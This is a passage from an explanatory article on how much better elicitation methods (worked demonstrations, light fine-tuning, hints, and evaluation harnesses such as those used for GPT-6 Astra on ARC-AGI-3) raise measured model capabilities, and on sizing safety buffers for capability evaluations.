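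This method can be applied to the PaLM results on some tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 90.8% with the worked demonstration, while the largest model scored 88.3% with the default prompt. The largest model took about 9 times as much compute, so the gain from the demonstration is equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in compute.

Measuring a prompt's gain in training compute makes sense only on tasks where more compute raises scores with the default prompt. On Redefine, the largest PaLM scored 71.4% with the worked demonstration, while the smallest scored 71.5% with the default prompt and took about one ten-thousandth of the compute to train. The formula would therefore give the worked demonstration a gain of about 1/10,000, even though it raised the largest model's score by 27 points.

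### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is another way to estimate what a model could do with better elicitation. The experimenter trains the model a little further on examples of the task instead of searching for a good prompt. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on tasks where models perform at chance until they pass some level of ability.

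They used OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training, and measured the ability of each saved version by its pretraining loss. They compared prompting with fine-tuning on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), a commonsense quiz and CoLA (grammar).

Fine-tuned models showed the same shape, flat and then rising, but the rise began in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it to weaker models still. Snell and colleagues describe a model's score at pretraining loss $L$ by

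$$A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here $B$ is the score at chance, $A$ is the slope of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, that turning point is

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants to fit. To predict when prompted models will start to improve, they set $D$ to the number of solved examples in the prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.7$. Models fine-tuned on 7,500 examples then start to improve at a loss of about 2.15, and those fine-tuned on 500 at about 2.01. If a prompt with five examples is treated as $D=5$, prompted models start to improve at 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 would see it do no better than guessing with the prompt, but could forecast from the fine-tuned models that prompted performance will start to improve at a slightly lower loss.

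On all four tests, the predicted turning points were within 0.1 of the true ones, measured in loss. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 1.8 to 1.7 takes a little more than twice the parameters, so the predictions are useful but their error is not negligible. In some cases, the method predicted the rise using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. The estimated distribution of likely turning points has a fairly long tail, so reporting a single number would overstate the certainty.

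The method forecasts when ordinary prompting will work, but the same data also show the elicitation gap, which is the difference between fine-tuned and prompted scores at the same loss. The size of the gap depends on how many fine-tuning examples the experimenter uses, since a few hundred may mostly show the model what the task is, while thousands may teach it something new.

Fine-tuning can also teach shortcuts. Snell and colleagues found that it raised the flat part of the curve, which they attribute mostly to trivial features of the training data. On Modus Tollens, a few examples could teach any model to answer "Yes" every time, which would score 100%. Snell and colleagues' formula also assumes that the score never falls as models improve, so anyone using it on the Prize tasks would have to change it first.

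### How much help a hint is worth

The hinted scaling law of van Adrichem and colleagues, like the method of Snell and colleagues, uses extra help to forecast the scores models get without it. The hints come from a worked solution, which an ordinary user doesn't have, so a hinted score isn't itself an estimate of the score a model would reach with better elicitation.

The law gives an exchange rate between hints and compute. Raising the hint strength $H$ by one has the same effect as raising the base-10 logarithm of compute by $\beta_2/\beta_1$. If $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=6$, a hint of strength 0.5 is worth 1.5 powers of ten, or about 32 times the compute. This is a compute-equivalent gain, except that the law gives one for every hint strength. The measured exchange rates were roughly constant for some combinations of hint and model family and less so for others.

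Forecasts that used hints in the prompt predicted the largest model's performance better than an ordinary scaling law in 17 of 19 comparisons. The ordinary law was sometimes far off. Based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score near 100% on competition mathematics, but that model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

Not every kind of help is informative. Suppose a program simply hands over the right answer with probability $H$. A model that scores $a$ alone then scores

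$$H+(1-H)a$$

Every model with $a=0$ gets the same score at each $H$, so the hinted scores give no information beyond the unhinted ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that this holds for any help whose effect depends only on the model's original score. Help is informative when models that score equally badly without it score differently with it. The same test applies to a demonstration that reverses a trend, because a demonstration that simply gave away the answer would show nothing about the models.

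On competition mathematics, mixing in a moderate amount of the predictions of a stronger model, the teacher, made the smaller Qwen2.5 models score higher than the larger ones. This kind of reversal was only a possibility with the Delphi models.

The smaller models had weaker preferences, so the teacher changed their choice of token more often. When the teacher and the model differed on the most likely next token, the teacher's choice was used 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Adjusting the teacher's influence to the strength of each model's own preferences mostly restored the usual order. The same nominal amount of help can therefore have a larger effect on one size of model than on another.

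The number of attempts can also change which model looks best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that all scored 3% or less, once by average score and again by the share of questions each model solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The rank correlation was 0.62 with 5 attempts and only 0.05 with 50. On competition mathematics, the two rankings agreed up to 50 attempts.

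Trying many methods is expensive on realistic tasks. One attempt by a frontier model at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000. One proposal is to replay part of a successful attempt as a hint and let the model finish, but its proposers haven't tested this.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the gap can be for a current model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

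ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports scores with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

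| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 points at high. The harness also changes how the score varies with reasoning effort. From low effort to maximum, the score rises by 45 points with the Standard harness but stays within about 3 points with the adapter. However, the adapter scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a trend to show.

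The adapter runs scored higher and also cost less, at $17,000 to $24,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI had already argued for such settings with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

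OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize also found a gap in the same direction when it tested Astra. Neither organisation says how much each setting contributed. Astra gained 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little reasoning to keep, so much of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the history.

The adapter differs from a worked demonstration because it contains no information about the games and only keeps what the model has already seen and thought. The high score is therefore much better evidence of existing ability than PaLM's score with a handwritten method.

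It is less obvious which score represents ordinary use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use the two settings, so their users get something closer to the adapter. On the Prize tasks, though, users get something closer to the lower score. OpenAI also has to recommend the settings to outside developers, some of whom presumably build products without them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because the harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

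Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Many people then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The two models differ by 55 points on the Standard harness, and the other 37 points of the 92-point gap come from Astra's change of harness and effort setting.

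### How large a safety margin should be

A developer can leave room for better methods that may appear after release. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", where protective measures start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. The buffer has to cover the difference between the tested score and $b_{t+\Delta}$, which nobody can measure before release. The best available guide to its size is how much past methods have raised scores.

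Their survey suggests that a small buffer would not be enough. A buffer equivalent to 5 times the training compute would be smaller than the gain from most of the techniques they examined, and people can combine techniques.

An earlier model's gains can also be a poor guide to a later model's. The two settings added 25 points to Sol's score. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives 87.7%, but Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at the same effort, so a buffer based on Sol would have been about 11 points too small. This is only a rough check, because Sol's gain is on the public games and Astra's scores are on a semi-private set.

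The PaLM scores show why the gap can grow with model size. The table gives the best-prompt score minus the default score, in percentage points.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the Unknown | 1.8 | 5.0 | 24.4 | 46.7 |
| NeQA | 10.0 | 9.7 | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| Redefine | 0.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 27.3 |
| Average of ten tasks | 2.5 | 30.9 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

On the first three tasks, a margin measured on the 8-billion-parameter model would be far too small for the largest one. This doesn't show in the average, which hardly changes after the second column. If one of these tasks tested a dangerous skill, the default scores would make the largest model look less capable than the smallest. On Into the Unknown and NeQA, it would be far more capable for someone with the right prompt.

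A developer could base the margin on better evidence by keeping older models of several sizes and retesting them whenever a new method appears. The gain at each size would show how much the original tests missed, and whether they missed more for larger models.
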